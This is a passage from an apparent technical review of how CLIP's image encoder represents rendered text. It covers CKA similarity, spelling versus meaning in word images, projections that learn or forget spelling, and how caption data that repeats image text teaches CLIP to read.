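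Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids this difficulty by comparing similarities instead of embeddings. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Put one model's embeddings of $n$ captions in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other model's in the rows of $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. The matrix $XX^T$ then holds the dot product of every caption with every other caption, according to the first model, and $YY^T$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices when each is written out as one long vector:

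$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(XX^T)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(YY^T)}{\|XX^T\|_F\,\|YY^T\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^TX\|_F^2}{\|X^TX\|_F\,\|Y^TY\|_F}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that the score ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if we rotate one model's embeddings or multiply them all by the same number.

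Vennam and colleagues print this formula with both norms in the denominator mistakenly squared. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) contains the same mistake. With the extra squares, a set of embeddings compared with itself would generally not score 1, and doubling all of one model's embeddings would divide the score by four. The scores Vennam and colleagues report look like ordinary CKA scores, so their mistake is probably only in the write-up.

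The table below uses three captions to show how the measure works and how it can mislead. The reference model places two captions about dogs by the sea together and the third far away. The coarse model gets this roughly right. The spelling model groups "a dog on a beach" with "a bowl on a bench", which looks similar. The crowded model gives each caption two numbers, the first of which is identical to the reference model's. All the numbers are invented, and every column already averages zero.

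| Caption | Reference | Coarse | Spelling | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) |
| "a puppy by the sea" | 1 | 0 | −2 | (1, −3) |
| "a bowl on a bench" | −2 | −1 | 1 | (−2, 0) |

The reference model's matrix of dot products has rows (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). The squares of its entries add up to 36, so its norm is 6. The coarse model's matrix has rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and its norm is 2. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9, so the CKA score is 9 / (6 × 2) = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the spelling model and 0.32 for the crowded one.

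The crowded model's score may seem unfair. It contains the reference model's arrangement in full, and a linear probe could read it off without error, but its second number varies more and pulls the two dog captions apart. Kornblith and colleagues show why this happens by rewriting CKA in terms of the directions along which each set of embeddings varies:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,(u_X^i\cdot u_Y^j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

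Each $u$ is a pattern of variation across the captions, and $\lambda$ measures how much of the variation it accounts for. CKA gives a lot of weight to agreement between two large patterns and almost none to agreement between small ones. It therefore measures how similar the two models' largest patterns of variation are, not how much information about the captions the models share.

The spelling model groups the wrong captions together and still scores 0.25, because some agreement is inevitable with so few captions. If we assign the reference model's three positions to the captions at random, the average score is 0.5. For two unrelated sets of embeddings that spread their variation evenly over $d_1$ and $d_2$ directions, the expected score is $\sqrt{d_1 d_2}/(n-1)$, which is 0.04 for 1,000 captions and 40 directions each. Some of this agreement comes from every caption resembling itself, which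 makes the diagonals of both matrices positive. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to set the diagonals to zero as part of the estimate.

### Scores above the supposed upper bound

Vennam and colleagues used 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They took the last hidden state of Llama 3, a language model trained only on text, as the reference representation of each caption. They expected rendered text to score between the controls and CLIP's own text encoder, which receives the captions as characters and doesn't have to recognise them in an image.

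The table gives scores for four fonts and two controls. "Image–Llama" compares the image encoder's output for rendered captions with Llama's representations, "Text–Llama" does the same for CLIP's text encoder, and "Image–Text" compares the two encoders.

| Captions | OpenClip: Image–Llama | Text–Llama | Image–Text | LAION-CLIP: Image–Llama | Text–Llama | Image–Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
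| Kenia | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Times New Roman | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Roboto | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Grey Qo | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Cipher, shift of 9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled characters | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Across the twelve fonts, the scores against Llama range from 0.13 to 0.27 for OpenClip and from 0.14 to 0.23 for LAION-CLIP. Vennam and colleagues conclude that the image encoder preserves the relationships between sentences only slightly less well than the text encoder.

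For OpenClip, however, four fonts score higher than the text encoder, which was meant to be the upper limit. Times New Roman, Tiny5 and Pacifico exceed it by 0.01, which may be noise, and Kenia exceeds it by 0.04. For LAION-CLIP, no font reaches the text encoder's score of 0.26.

OpenClip's higher score on captions rendered in Kenia doesn't show that it understands them better as images than as text. The text encoder's score is not a mathematical limit on the image encoder's score. Like the crowded model in the example, the text encoder could contain all the information reflected in Llama's arrangement and still score low if its embeddings also vary strongly in some other respect. An image encoder with less information could then score higher.

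CLIP's text encoder is also an odd upper bound to use for sentence meaning. *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (2023) finds that CLIP-style encoders match human similarity ratings of COCO caption pairs less well than encoders trained on text alone, but are better at telling whether two captions describe the same photograph. *Seeing Syntax* (2024) likewise finds that the text encoders of vision-language models learn less about syntax than text-only models do. So even an image encoder that matched CLIP's text encoder perfectly might capture only a limited part of sentence meaning.

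Differences in architecture can also affect CKA. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA scores between recurrent networks cluster by network type, and *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. But architecture should favour CLIP's text encoder, which processes text tokens much as Llama does, so it doesn't explain why sentences rendered in some fonts score higher than the text encoder.

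The font rankings are another reason for caution. Vennam and colleagues chose Roboto for the controls because it performs best, and it ties for the top sentiment score on MR. But in OpenClip, seven fonts have higher CKA scores than Roboto, and Kenia, whose letters are broken, has the highest. If CKA mainly measured how well the encoder understands the captions, we would expect the two experiments to produce more similar rankings of which fonts are easy to read.

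The control rows are more informative than the fonts. LAION-CLIP's two encoders have a CKA score of 0.38 with each other on shuffled captions. Because these captions have no meaning, the similarity must come from something else, perhaps the length of the strings or the letters in them, and some of the 0.72 for Roboto could have the same source. OpenClip scores only 0.10 on shuffled captions, so the similarity between its encoders on readable captions is harder to explain this way.

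LAION-CLIP's text encoder also scores 0.19 against Llama on ciphered captions. Its image encoder scores no higher than that on readable captions in five of the twelve fonts. Vennam and colleagues don't specify whether Llama received the original or the ciphered captions. If it received the originals, the 0.19 probably reflects repeated words, since two captions that both mention a dog still share a string after encryption. If Llama also received ciphered text, the 0.19 measures how similarly the two models represent gibberish. Either way, a model can score 0.19 without understanding the captions.

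The number of captions may also matter. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested CKA on growing samples of ImageNet photographs and found that most variants stabilized at about 10,000 images, ten times the number of captions used here. CKA may need fewer captions than photographs to stabilize, but confidence intervals would have helped show whether the small differences between fonts are real.

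### Words without their order

A COCO caption typically names visible things, such as a man, a horse and a field. An encoder that recognized these words but ignored their order would place captions about horses near one another, as would a language model. The encoder would put "a man on a horse" and "a horse on a man" in the same place, but captions like the second are so rare in COCO that this mistake would hardly affect the score.

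The sentiment experiment has the same limitation, and the shuffling control doesn't fix it, because scrambling letters destroys the words as well as their order. Shuffling whole words would change only their order.

He, Trott and Khosla, in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, ran a control of this kind in a related setting. They compared image-only models with language models and found that the two arrange photographs and their descriptions in partly similar ways. The similarity survived changes that affected only the appearance of the pictures, but collapsed when they scrambled the order of the words. Since they didn't use rendered text, this can't tell us what CLIP does with a written sentence. It does suggest that a measure of alignment can be sensitive to word order, which makes the control worth running on rendered captions. (Scrambled sentences are also unfamiliar to a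 language model, so a drop in the score wouldn't be entirely due to lost meaning.)

Researchers already debate whether CLIP uses word order when it matches photographs to ordinary captions. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark in which some tests require a model to tell a picture's real caption from a version with the words reordered. The paper found that vision-language models tend to treat a caption as an unordered collection of words.

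CLIP has trouble matching an image of a red cube and a blue sphere with the caption that assigns the colours correctly. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses linear probes to show that CLIP does encode which colour belongs to which object, and that the trouble arises when it compares an image with a text. By analogy, the image encoder could retain the word order of a rendered sentence even if CLIP doesn't use it to match images with captions. Training a probe to separate reordered pairs like "not dull but clever" and "not clever but dull" would test this directly.

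### Comparing rendered sentences with human judgements

A later test, Visual STS, comes closer to measuring sentence meaning because it needs neither a sentiment label nor a language model as the reference. It is named after the semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks that supplied its sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity of meaning. Xiao and colleagues drew each sentence as an image and computed the similarity between the two image embeddings in each pair. They then compared the resulting ranking of the pairs with the human ranking, where a score of 100 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

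| Model | What it learned from | Score on English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| E5-V | Pictures and text, then pairs of sentences | 79.3 |
| EVA-CLIP (largest version) | Pictures with captions | 72.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION data | Pictures with captions | 65.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's weights | Pictures with captions | 64.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | Pictures only | 14.3 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 13.0 |

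The two ViT-L/14 models have the same architecture and their scores differ by little more than a point, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's private training data. It also doesn't depend on a trained probe, which could itself have supplied the knowledge of meaning.

This test includes the image-only models missing from Vennam and colleagues' study, and the gap between them and the caption-trained models is very large. This fits the view that captions make the difference. However, the models were also trained on different pictures, and the test uses the embeddings as they are. If an image-only model encoded some information about meaning in directions that vary little, its similarity scores would barely reflect it. There is evidence that some image-only models do group written words by meaning.

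E5-V, which is built on a multimodal language model, scores 86.0 when it receives the same sentences as characters and 79.3 when it receives them as images. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect text recognition. They also note that E5-V had an advantage over the other models because its further training used the kind of sentence pairs commonly used to prepare models for this task.

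CLIP's score of 64.5 is better evidence than the sentiment probes that it is sensitive to what sentences are about. But sentences that people judge to be similar usually share words, so an encoder that represents only the words could rank many of the pairs correctly. Rendering the same sentences with their words in random order, while keeping the original human ratings, would show how much of the score depends on more than which words appear.

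## Does the encoder represent what a word means or only how it is spelled?

Tests on whole sentences don't show whether CLIP relates words by meaning or only recognises them one at a time. Tests on single words come closer to showing this. In some of the earliest detailed ones, from 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image encoder handles writing separately from the things the writing names.

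### Matching photographs to written names

Their first experiment leaves out the text encoder. Instead of comparing a photograph with captions, they drew the name of every category on a white background and passed the drawings through the image encoder. They then gave each photograph the category whose drawing had the most similar embedding. This worked for 15.58% of the photographs in Places365, a collection covering 365 kinds of scene, and for 10.58% of those in ImageNet. Random guessing would be right 0.27% of the time with 365 categories and 0.1% of the time with 1,000. (The paper's table lists these two chance figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

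The encoder therefore connects some written names with the things they name. This connection is much weaker than the one between photographs and captions. Ordinary zero-shot classification with bare category names is 37.25% accurate on Places365 and 56.72% accurate on ImageNet.

Gjølbye and colleagues found a stronger connection in a CLIP model by averaging over many images. They took the mean vector of up to 50 photographs for each ImageNet category and the mean response to each written name over 96 backgrounds, then subtracted each set's overall average from its members. For 85.5% of the 200 names they tested, the right category was among the ten most similar out of 1,000, and for at least half of the names it came first. Subtracting the averages probably helps because some written names may resemble photographs in general and so rank too high in comparisons. The names were also easier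 to match than ImageNet's full list, because Gjølbye and colleagues chose single words that clearly name one category.

Even so, the average cosine similarity between a name's vector and its category's vector was only 0.237, or an angle of about 76 degrees. A written name's vector can be closer to those of photographs of the right thing than to those of any other photographs, even though most of it points in other directions.

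This helps explain a more negative conclusion in *Language-biased image classification* (2022), that the image encoder's representation of a superimposed word is not shared with its representation of images. In that experiment, CLIP chose a broad or specific category for photographs that had a broad word, like "animal", or a more specific one, like "dog", written over them. The words interfered with CLIP's choices even when the word and the choice were at different levels, but the effect didn't depend on whether the word was related in meaning to the picture. An angle of 76 degrees supports the paper's conclusion if sharing means having nearly the same vector, but both matching experiments contradict it if sharing only means that a name is closer to the right photographs than to the wrong ones.

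### Reading strings that mean nothing

CLIP can read strings without knowing a meaning for them. Materzyńska and colleagues made images of nonsense strings, and CLIP matched 61.77% of the images to the right string out of 20,000. For real words, it matched 76.38%. When matching strings to images instead, it scored 79.19% for nonsense strings and 91.46% for real words. CLIP had probably never seen most of the nonsense strings in a picture, so it was probably not just recognising words it had learned.

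The gap of almost 15 points might suggest that knowing a word helps the image encoder to read it. But much of the gap seems to arise in matching images to text. In another of their tests, CLIP has to match a photograph with a string written on it to a drawing of the same string on a white background. Both inputs are images, so the text encoder plays no part, and the scores are 98.87% for real words and 95.64% for nonsense. (The lettering in the two images may look alike, so letter shapes alone might be enough for this match.)

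The strings themselves may also explain some of the gap. If all lengths from three to eight letters were equally common, about 3,300 of the 20,000 nonsense strings would have three letters, out of only 17,576 possible. Changing one letter of such a string gives 75 others, and about 14 of those would also be on the list. An eight-letter string would almost never have a match that close. A list of real words has far fewer three-letter strings, so it has fewer of these near matches.

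When the researchers pooled real words and nonsense into a single set of 40,000, CLIP matched 60.66% of the drawings. If CLIP confused real words only with other real words, and nonsense only with other nonsense, the pooled score would be the average of the two separate scores, about 69%. So CLIP paired roughly 8% of the drawings with a string of the other kind when it would otherwise have matched them correctly. It evidently doesn't keep familiar words apart from nonsense that resembles them.

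An encoder could also match most of the nonsense strings in these tests by registering which letters each one contains and ignoring their order, because few random strings are rearrangements of one another. A five-letter string has at most 119 rearrangements among nearly 12 million possible strings of that length, so the chance that the list contains one is about 3%. In Goh and colleagues' word vectors, "Pairs", a rearrangement of "Paris", appears near "France", which suggests that CLIP may represent letter order only loosely.

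### How the projections work

Materzyńska and colleagues next looked for a subspace of CLIP's embedding space that captures written text ("learn to spell") and another that leaves it out ("forget to spell"). For each, they kept both encoders frozen and trained a matrix $W$ that maps each 512-number embedding to a shorter vector.

Each training example has five parts: a photograph $p$, for example of a tiger; its label $c$, "an image of a tiger"; a randomly chosen string $s$, such as "physics"; a drawing $w$ of that string on a white background; and a copy $q$ of the photograph with the string written on it. Half of the strings are English words and half are nonsense.

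Let $D(a,b)$ be a contrastive loss like CLIP's, applied after the projection to match each $a$ with its own $b$. The full loss for "learn to spell" is

$$L_{\text{spell}} = D(w,s) + D(q,w) + D(q,s) - D(q,p) - D(p,c) - D(q,c) + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^T\rVert$$

When the loss is minimised, the terms with a plus sign pull together inputs that share a string, and the terms with a minus sign push apart inputs that share only the tiger. "Forget to spell" reverses the six signs, so the tiger photograph with "physics" on it should end up close to the clean photograph and far from the drawing of "physics".

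The last term is a penalty that keeps the rows of $W$ close to length 1 and at right angles to each other. A matrix with this property can discard directions of the embedding space, but it can't stretch the ones it keeps. At the full 512 dimensions, it amounts to a rotation, which leaves every similarity unchanged, and CLIP's scores stayed nearly the same. Without the penalty, training can distort the space to fit its examples. On IIIT5K, the collection of words cropped from photographs, using a 64-dimensional "learn to spell" matrix matched 61.17% of the images to the right word out of 1,772 with the penalty and 39.00% without it. CLIP's full embedding got 63.00%.

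Materzyńska and colleagues chose the number of dimensions by trying every multiple of 32 up to 512, using only the loss that matches drawings to strings. Accuracy on nonsense strings was highest at 64 dimensions and fell steadily as they added more. Discarding seven-eighths of the dimensions improves reading because a cosine similarity over the whole embedding also reflects variation unrelated to the string. This doesn't mean that CLIP's reading ability has 64 dimensions, since a 128-dimensional projection did better than the 64-dimensional one on IIIT5K, scoring 63.20%.

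### What each projection keeps

The table gives the results for the two versions the researchers chose as their final models. Each uses four of the six matching terms in the full loss. The "forget to spell" matrix keeps 256 dimensions. All scores are percentages of correct matches. The string tests use 20,258 real words and the same number of nonsense strings.

| Match | Strings | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
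|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph to its label | – | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| Photograph with writing to its label | Both | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
| Drawing of a string to the string | Real | 76.27 | 91.89 | 1.39 |
| | Nonsense | 61.88 | 88.15 | 0.09 |
| Photograph with writing to the string | Real | 62.57 | 90.30 | 0.18 |
| | Nonsense | 48.52 | 84.77 | 0.05 |
| Photograph with writing to a drawing of the string | Real | 98.87 | 99.55 | 9.14 |
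| | Nonsense | 95.64 | 99.10 | 1.98 |
| Photograph with writing to the clean photograph | Real | 89.97 | 1.21 | 97.84 |
| | Nonsense | 89.53 | 0.98 | 98.42 |

"Learn to spell" improves reading considerably but reduces photograph classification almost to chance. This is partly because the loss pushes photographs apart, but an earlier version trained only to match drawings to strings also classified only 0.99% of photographs correctly. So the directions most useful for matching strings carry very little information about what a photograph shows.

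The improvement is larger for nonsense strings than for real words, which cuts the gap between them to less than four points. The image embeddings must already have contained most of the information needed to identify the nonsense strings, even though the full embeddings often led to the wrong match.

The "forget to spell" projection almost eliminates reading. It lowers accuracy on clean photographs by about six points but raises it from 33.04% to 40.62% on photographs with writing on them. Although its training used only lettering added by software, the projection also helps with real typographic attacks, raising accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs that the team collected to test them.

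Materzyńska and colleagues conclude that they can cleanly separate spelling from the visual processing of natural images. The table largely supports this for their two projections, although they trained each one separately. The penalty keeps the directions within each matrix at right angles to one another, but neither loss requires the 64 directions of "learn to spell" to be at right angles to the 256 of "forget to spell".

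### Does word meaning disappear along with spelling?

It is easy to read more into this result and conclude that CLIP's knowledge of a written word is separate from its knowledge of the word's meaning. The experiment doesn't establish that. Suppose the embedding of a photograph with a word on it is

$$h = h_{\text{scene}} + h_{\text{spelling}} + h_{\text{meaning}}$$

where the last two terms come from the written word. The clean photograph has only the first term. A projection trained to give both photographs the same vector has to remove the other two, so it has no reason to keep the word's meaning when it discards the spelling.

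"Learn to spell" has a similar ambiguity. Its training matches images of strings to the text encoder's embeddings of those strings. The match has to rely on letters for nonsense strings, but it can also use meaning for real words if both encoders represent that meaning. The supposed spelling subspace could therefore contain some word meaning.

To find out, one could repeat the first experiment with the projected vectors. If a drawing of the word "playground" still matched photographs of playgrounds after "forget to spell", the projection would have removed the spelling but kept the meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues don't report this test. The triplets that Gjølbye and colleagues assembled could also be used to test whether *torch* is closer to *flashlight* or to *touch* after the projection.

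The published tables contain a hint that some meaning survives. One version of "forget to spell" was trained only to preserve what photographs show, with no term that pushes matching strings apart. It matched 8.47% of drawings of real words to the right string, compared with 0.5% of drawings of nonsense words. In the original embeddings the two scores were much closer, at about 76% and 62%. We would expect a large advantage for real words if a drawing of the word "tiger" and the string "tiger" both have a component along the direction for photographed tigers, because a nonsense string has no such component. The advantage also appears when both inputs are images, where the same version scores 21.21% for real words and 4.96% for nonsense.

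Meaning is one possible explanation, but some unrelated detectors for familiar words may have survived the projection instead. To tell which, one would have to check which wrong words the drawings match. Frequent matches between a drawing of "tiger" and the word "leopard" would favour meaning, while frequent matches with "tigers" or "timer" would favour spelling.

After the projection, accuracy on photographs with writing is still almost ten points lower than on clean photographs, which also fits the idea of a shared direction. If the word "tiger" pushes an embedding in the same direction as a tiger does, no linear projection can remove the word's effect without also making tigers harder to recognise. But the lettering also covers part of the picture, and the projection doesn't remove all the spelling information, so not all of the gap can be attributed to meaning.

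Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to steer an image generator, which adjusts a picture until its CLIP embedding matches that of a text prompt as closely as possible. With ordinary CLIP, the prompt "peas" produces a picture of peas with letters of the word in it. With the "forget to spell" projection, the peas remain and the letters disappear, while "learn to spell" produces imperfect but legible lettering. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) gets a similar effect to "forget to spell" by adding a prefix to the text prompt. Pictures generated this way for "peas" and "corn" still show peas and corn, but any writing in them is nonsense.

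These pictures show that the meaning of a *prompt* can survive without its spelling. But they give little evidence about how the image encoder handles a written word, because the prompt reaches CLIP as characters through the text encoder. Goh and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that the king and queen analogy worked with rendered words once they had masked the units that respond to spelling. At least in that model, removing some of the spelling information left enough meaning for the analogy.

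### Synonyms against look-alikes

In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma test spelling against meaning more directly and compare their influence across the encoder's layers. Their dataset, ToT, contains synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and paronyms, which look similar but have different meanings.

Without such pairs, it is hard to tell what a layer represents. *Dyslexify* (2025), for example, trains linear probes at each layer of several CLIP models to identify a category name written over a photograph. These probes can succeed whether the layer represents the name's letters or its meaning.

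Wang and Ma also measure how the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings changes from layer to layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a set of points varies, and it can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. The points on a sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if someone rolls the sheet into a tube. Similarly, if a set of word images differed only in the size and horizontal position of the word, their embeddings would have an intrinsic dimension of about 2, even though each embedding has 512 numbers.

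There are several ways to estimate it. A common one, called TwoNN, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^d$. If the density of points is roughly constant over these short distances, the probability that the second neighbour is more than $t$ times as far away as the first is

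$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}$$

On a line, then, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away half of the time. In a plane this happens a quarter of the time, and in ten dimensions only once in 1,024 times. Ratios close to 1 therefore point to a high dimension. With $n$ points, the estimate is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

Four points with ratios of 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 would give 4 / 1.38, or about 2.9. A real estimate needs many more points.

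### What changes from layer to layer

Wang and Ma find that representations of spelling and meaning compete in the early layers. In later layers, the intrinsic dimension falls and accuracy on meaning rises, but they attribute most of that improvement to the encoder distinguishing similar spellings better. They see a clear separation by meaning only in the final block, which they describe in their lay summary as the last few layers.

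Accuracy on a test of meaning can rise because of spelling. For example, a test might count a success when *torch* is more similar to *flashlight* than to *touch*. The similarities in this table are invented.

| What the layer can do | *torch* and *flashlight* | *torch* and *touch* | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect rough letter shapes | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| Tell the two spellings apart | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
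| Group synonyms together | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |

The encoder passes the test in the second row only because *touch* has moved away from *torch*. *Flashlight* is no closer to *torch* than it was in the first row. Reporting only the success rate would therefore make the encoder appear to represent meaning earlier than it does.

The fall in intrinsic dimension can't answer this question either. As an encoder discards a word's position, size and font, its embeddings vary in fewer ways and the words become easier to distinguish, whether the encoder then organises them by spelling or by meaning.

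The choice of words can also affect the estimate. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, varied the number of different final words in the texts they gave to language models. When there were few different words overall, the sets with fewer had a higher intrinsic dimension, but when there were many, the sets with more did. Comparing the same words across layers is safer in this respect than comparing a list of synonyms with a list of look-alikes.

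Wang and Ma say in their lay summary that most layers treat words as visual textures. That description may fit the early layers, but it understates what the encoder represents by its final layers. Matching random strings requires information about particular letters, not just the general look of writing.

They also fine-tuned the final block to distinguish meaningful words from meaningless text patterns, and report that this makes the model more robust to typographic attacks. That fits their account of where meaning appears, but robustness is only an indirect sign of understanding, because an encoder could resist the attack by ignoring all writing. Understanding the word "pizza" also wouldn't necessarily stop an encoder from classifying a chihuahua labelled "pizza" as a pizza.

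### A late step from letters to meaning

Materzyńska and colleagues find that written names match photographs in the final embedding, the only stage they measured. Wang and Ma find that most of the encoder works on the appearance of words, and that meaning emerges in a block before the final embedding. An encoder that works out the letters first and connects some of the words with meanings near the end would produce both results.

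The encoder seems to represent both what words mean and how they are spelled. Written names match photographs of the right things at many times the chance rate, which would be hard to explain if the encoder represented no word meaning. Wang and Ma's results contradict the idea that this meaning builds up steadily from the first layer. The encoder also handles nonsense strings, which it would fail on if it represented only whole words and not letters.

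Wang and Ma present the late appearance of meaning as a challenge to the assumption that understanding builds gradually with depth. A late step is less surprising for written words, though, than it would be for objects. Fur and pointed ears suggest a cat before the encoder has put the whole animal together, but the letters "tor" don't suggest a source of light, and *torch* differs from *touch* by a single letter. An encoder has to identify most of a word before it can connect the word with a meaning, so it would need most of its layers for spelling even if it understood the word perfectly at the end.

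The training objective may also lead word meanings to appear mainly in later layers. The loss compares the image encoder with the text encoder only at the final embedding. If the image encoder learns word meanings by matching how the text encoder arranges captions, training doesn't directly require that arrangement in earlier layers.

Gjølbye and colleagues' measurements suggest that the shift from spelling to meaning is more gradual than "only in the final block" implies. In their CLIP model, rendered nouns begin to group into categories such as animals and foods from the middle of the network. Countries and their capitals become neighbours only at the last two depths measured. Perhaps broad topics appear first and more specific relations later. The grouping by category is modest even at the end of the network, where on average 30% of a noun's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own category,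 compared with 18% in an untrained transformer.

Spelling still strongly affects the encoder's output. In Gjølbye and colleagues' CLIP model, a word's ten nearest neighbours include its look-alike 85% of the time but its synonym only 20% of the time. In text encoders that receive the words as characters, they include the synonym 69 to 74% of the time. The 85% overstates the effect of spelling, because changing one letter leaves most of the pixels unchanged, and even in the untrained transformer the neighbours include the look-alike 33% of the time.

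An encoder that is more sensitive to spelling doesn't necessarily represent more meaning, either. SigLIP2-B, a more recent caption-trained encoder, scores 95% on look-alikes, higher than CLIP, and always finds the related form of a word, such as *roads* for *road*. But it finds only 6% of the synonyms, and 18% of the capitals compared with CLIP's 55%. Part of the difference may come from using averaged patch tokens for SigLIP2-B and the class token for CLIP.

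## When does reading appear in training, and why?

Experiments on finished models can't show when CLIP learned to read or why. It most likely learned because some captions repeat words visible in their pictures. Suppose a batch of 32,768 pairs contains pictures of 20 novels, each with a caption that gives the title. At the start of training, the right caption gets a probability of about 1 in 32,768, so the loss is about ln 32,768, or 10.4. An encoder that recognises books but can't read their titles can rule out all but the 20 captions about novels. It spreads its probability over those 20, so its loss on each book is ln 20, or about 3.0. If it can also read the titles, the loss falls almost to zero.

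The image encoder can do this without understanding the titles. The text encoder has to give "Emma" a different vector from the other titles, and the image encoder has to give the printed word a vector similar to the text encoder's. Training therefore rewards matching spellings, and how strongly it does so depends on how often captions repeat the text printed in the picture.

### Captions that repeat the picture

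Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how much captions repeat the text in their images in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. They ran a text-recognition program, DeepSolo, on the images and calculated the share of each caption's distinct words that the program found in the image. If a book cover is printed with "Emma" and "Jane Austen" and the caption is "Emma by Jane Austen paperback", the share is three words out of five, or 60%.

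The program found text in 54.6% of the images. In 61% of those, or a third of the whole collection, at least one word also appeared in the caption. (The 61% comes from the paper's counts, but the figure in its introduction is over 90%.) Across the collection, 15.4% of caption words exactly matched a word in the image, and 30.5% did with approximate matching, which allows for the program's misspellings but may also match different words with similar spellings.

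These figures come from a collection filtered with an earlier CLIP model. LAION's creators kept only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28, and a model that reads will give higher scores to captions that repeat the text in the image. Lin and colleagues also examined CC12M, which was built without CLIP, and found that 37% of its images contained text and 6.2% of caption words matched that text exactly. Captions on the web evidently often repeat the text in images, and filtering with CLIP probably increases the share that do. A new model trained on the filtered pairs then benefits even more from learning to read.

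To see how much text in images contributes to CLIP's similarity scores, Lin and colleagues erased the text and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas with the shape and position of the text in another image. The scores are average similarities between image and caption in OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

| Image | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| No text found | 0.322 |
| Text found, image unaltered | 0.336 |
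| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Control for erasing all text | 0.326 |
| Only words repeated in the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Control for erasing repeated words | 0.334 |

Erasing only the words in the picture that also appear in the caption lowers CLIP's score by 0.037, while the control lowers it by 0.002. The 0.037 drop is large, given that pairs needed a score of only 0.28 to enter the collection. Erasing the remaining text makes little further difference, so the text's effect on the score comes mainly from the words that the picture and caption share.

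Erasing the text lowers the score on average but raises it for some images, as one would expect when the text is a watermark or a name on a bag that has nothing to do with the caption. The way the pairs were selected also inflates the average drop, since some pairs must have reached 0.28 only because of their text. Erasing text from unfiltered web images would probably lower the score less.

### What models learn from repeated text

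The erasure experiment shows that a trained CLIP uses the repeated words, but not that those words taught it to read. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained new models on different selections from LAION-2B. The table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet trained on three million image-text pairs from each selection.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
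| No text in any image | 22.8% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% |
| Text in every image, no caption word repeated | 19.3% |
| Text in every image, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% |
| Text in every image, all caption words repeated | 1.2% |

A model trained on images that contain text does almost as well as one trained on a random selection of image-caption pairs, as long as the captions ignore the text. When the captions repeat the text, the model learns much less about what the pictures show. Some of the loss may come from the pictures themselves, since book covers and presentation slides contain fewer of the animals and objects in ImageNet than ordinary photographs do.

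CLIP models learn to recognise text better when more of their training images contain it. Lin and colleagues drew single words on plain backgrounds and measured the similarity between each drawing and its word. Models trained only on images with text scored higher than models trained on random image-caption pairs or on images without text. More overlap between the captions and the text in the images didn't raise the score further, perhaps because captions that repeat an image's text in full tend to be short.

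The measure is weak because it uses only the similarity between a drawing and its own word, and CLIP models differ in how similar they make images and captions in general. Comparing each drawing with the wrong words as well would have shown how well the models can tell words apart.

This problem doesn't affect the results from BLIP, another kind of vision-language model. Lin and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of selection, then fine-tuned it on various tasks. On TextCaps, where captions depend on text in the image, BLIP found the right image for a caption 70.1% of the time after training on images with text and 31.8% after training on images without. On ordinary COCO photographs, it scored 42.9% after training on images with text and 50.0% after training on images without.

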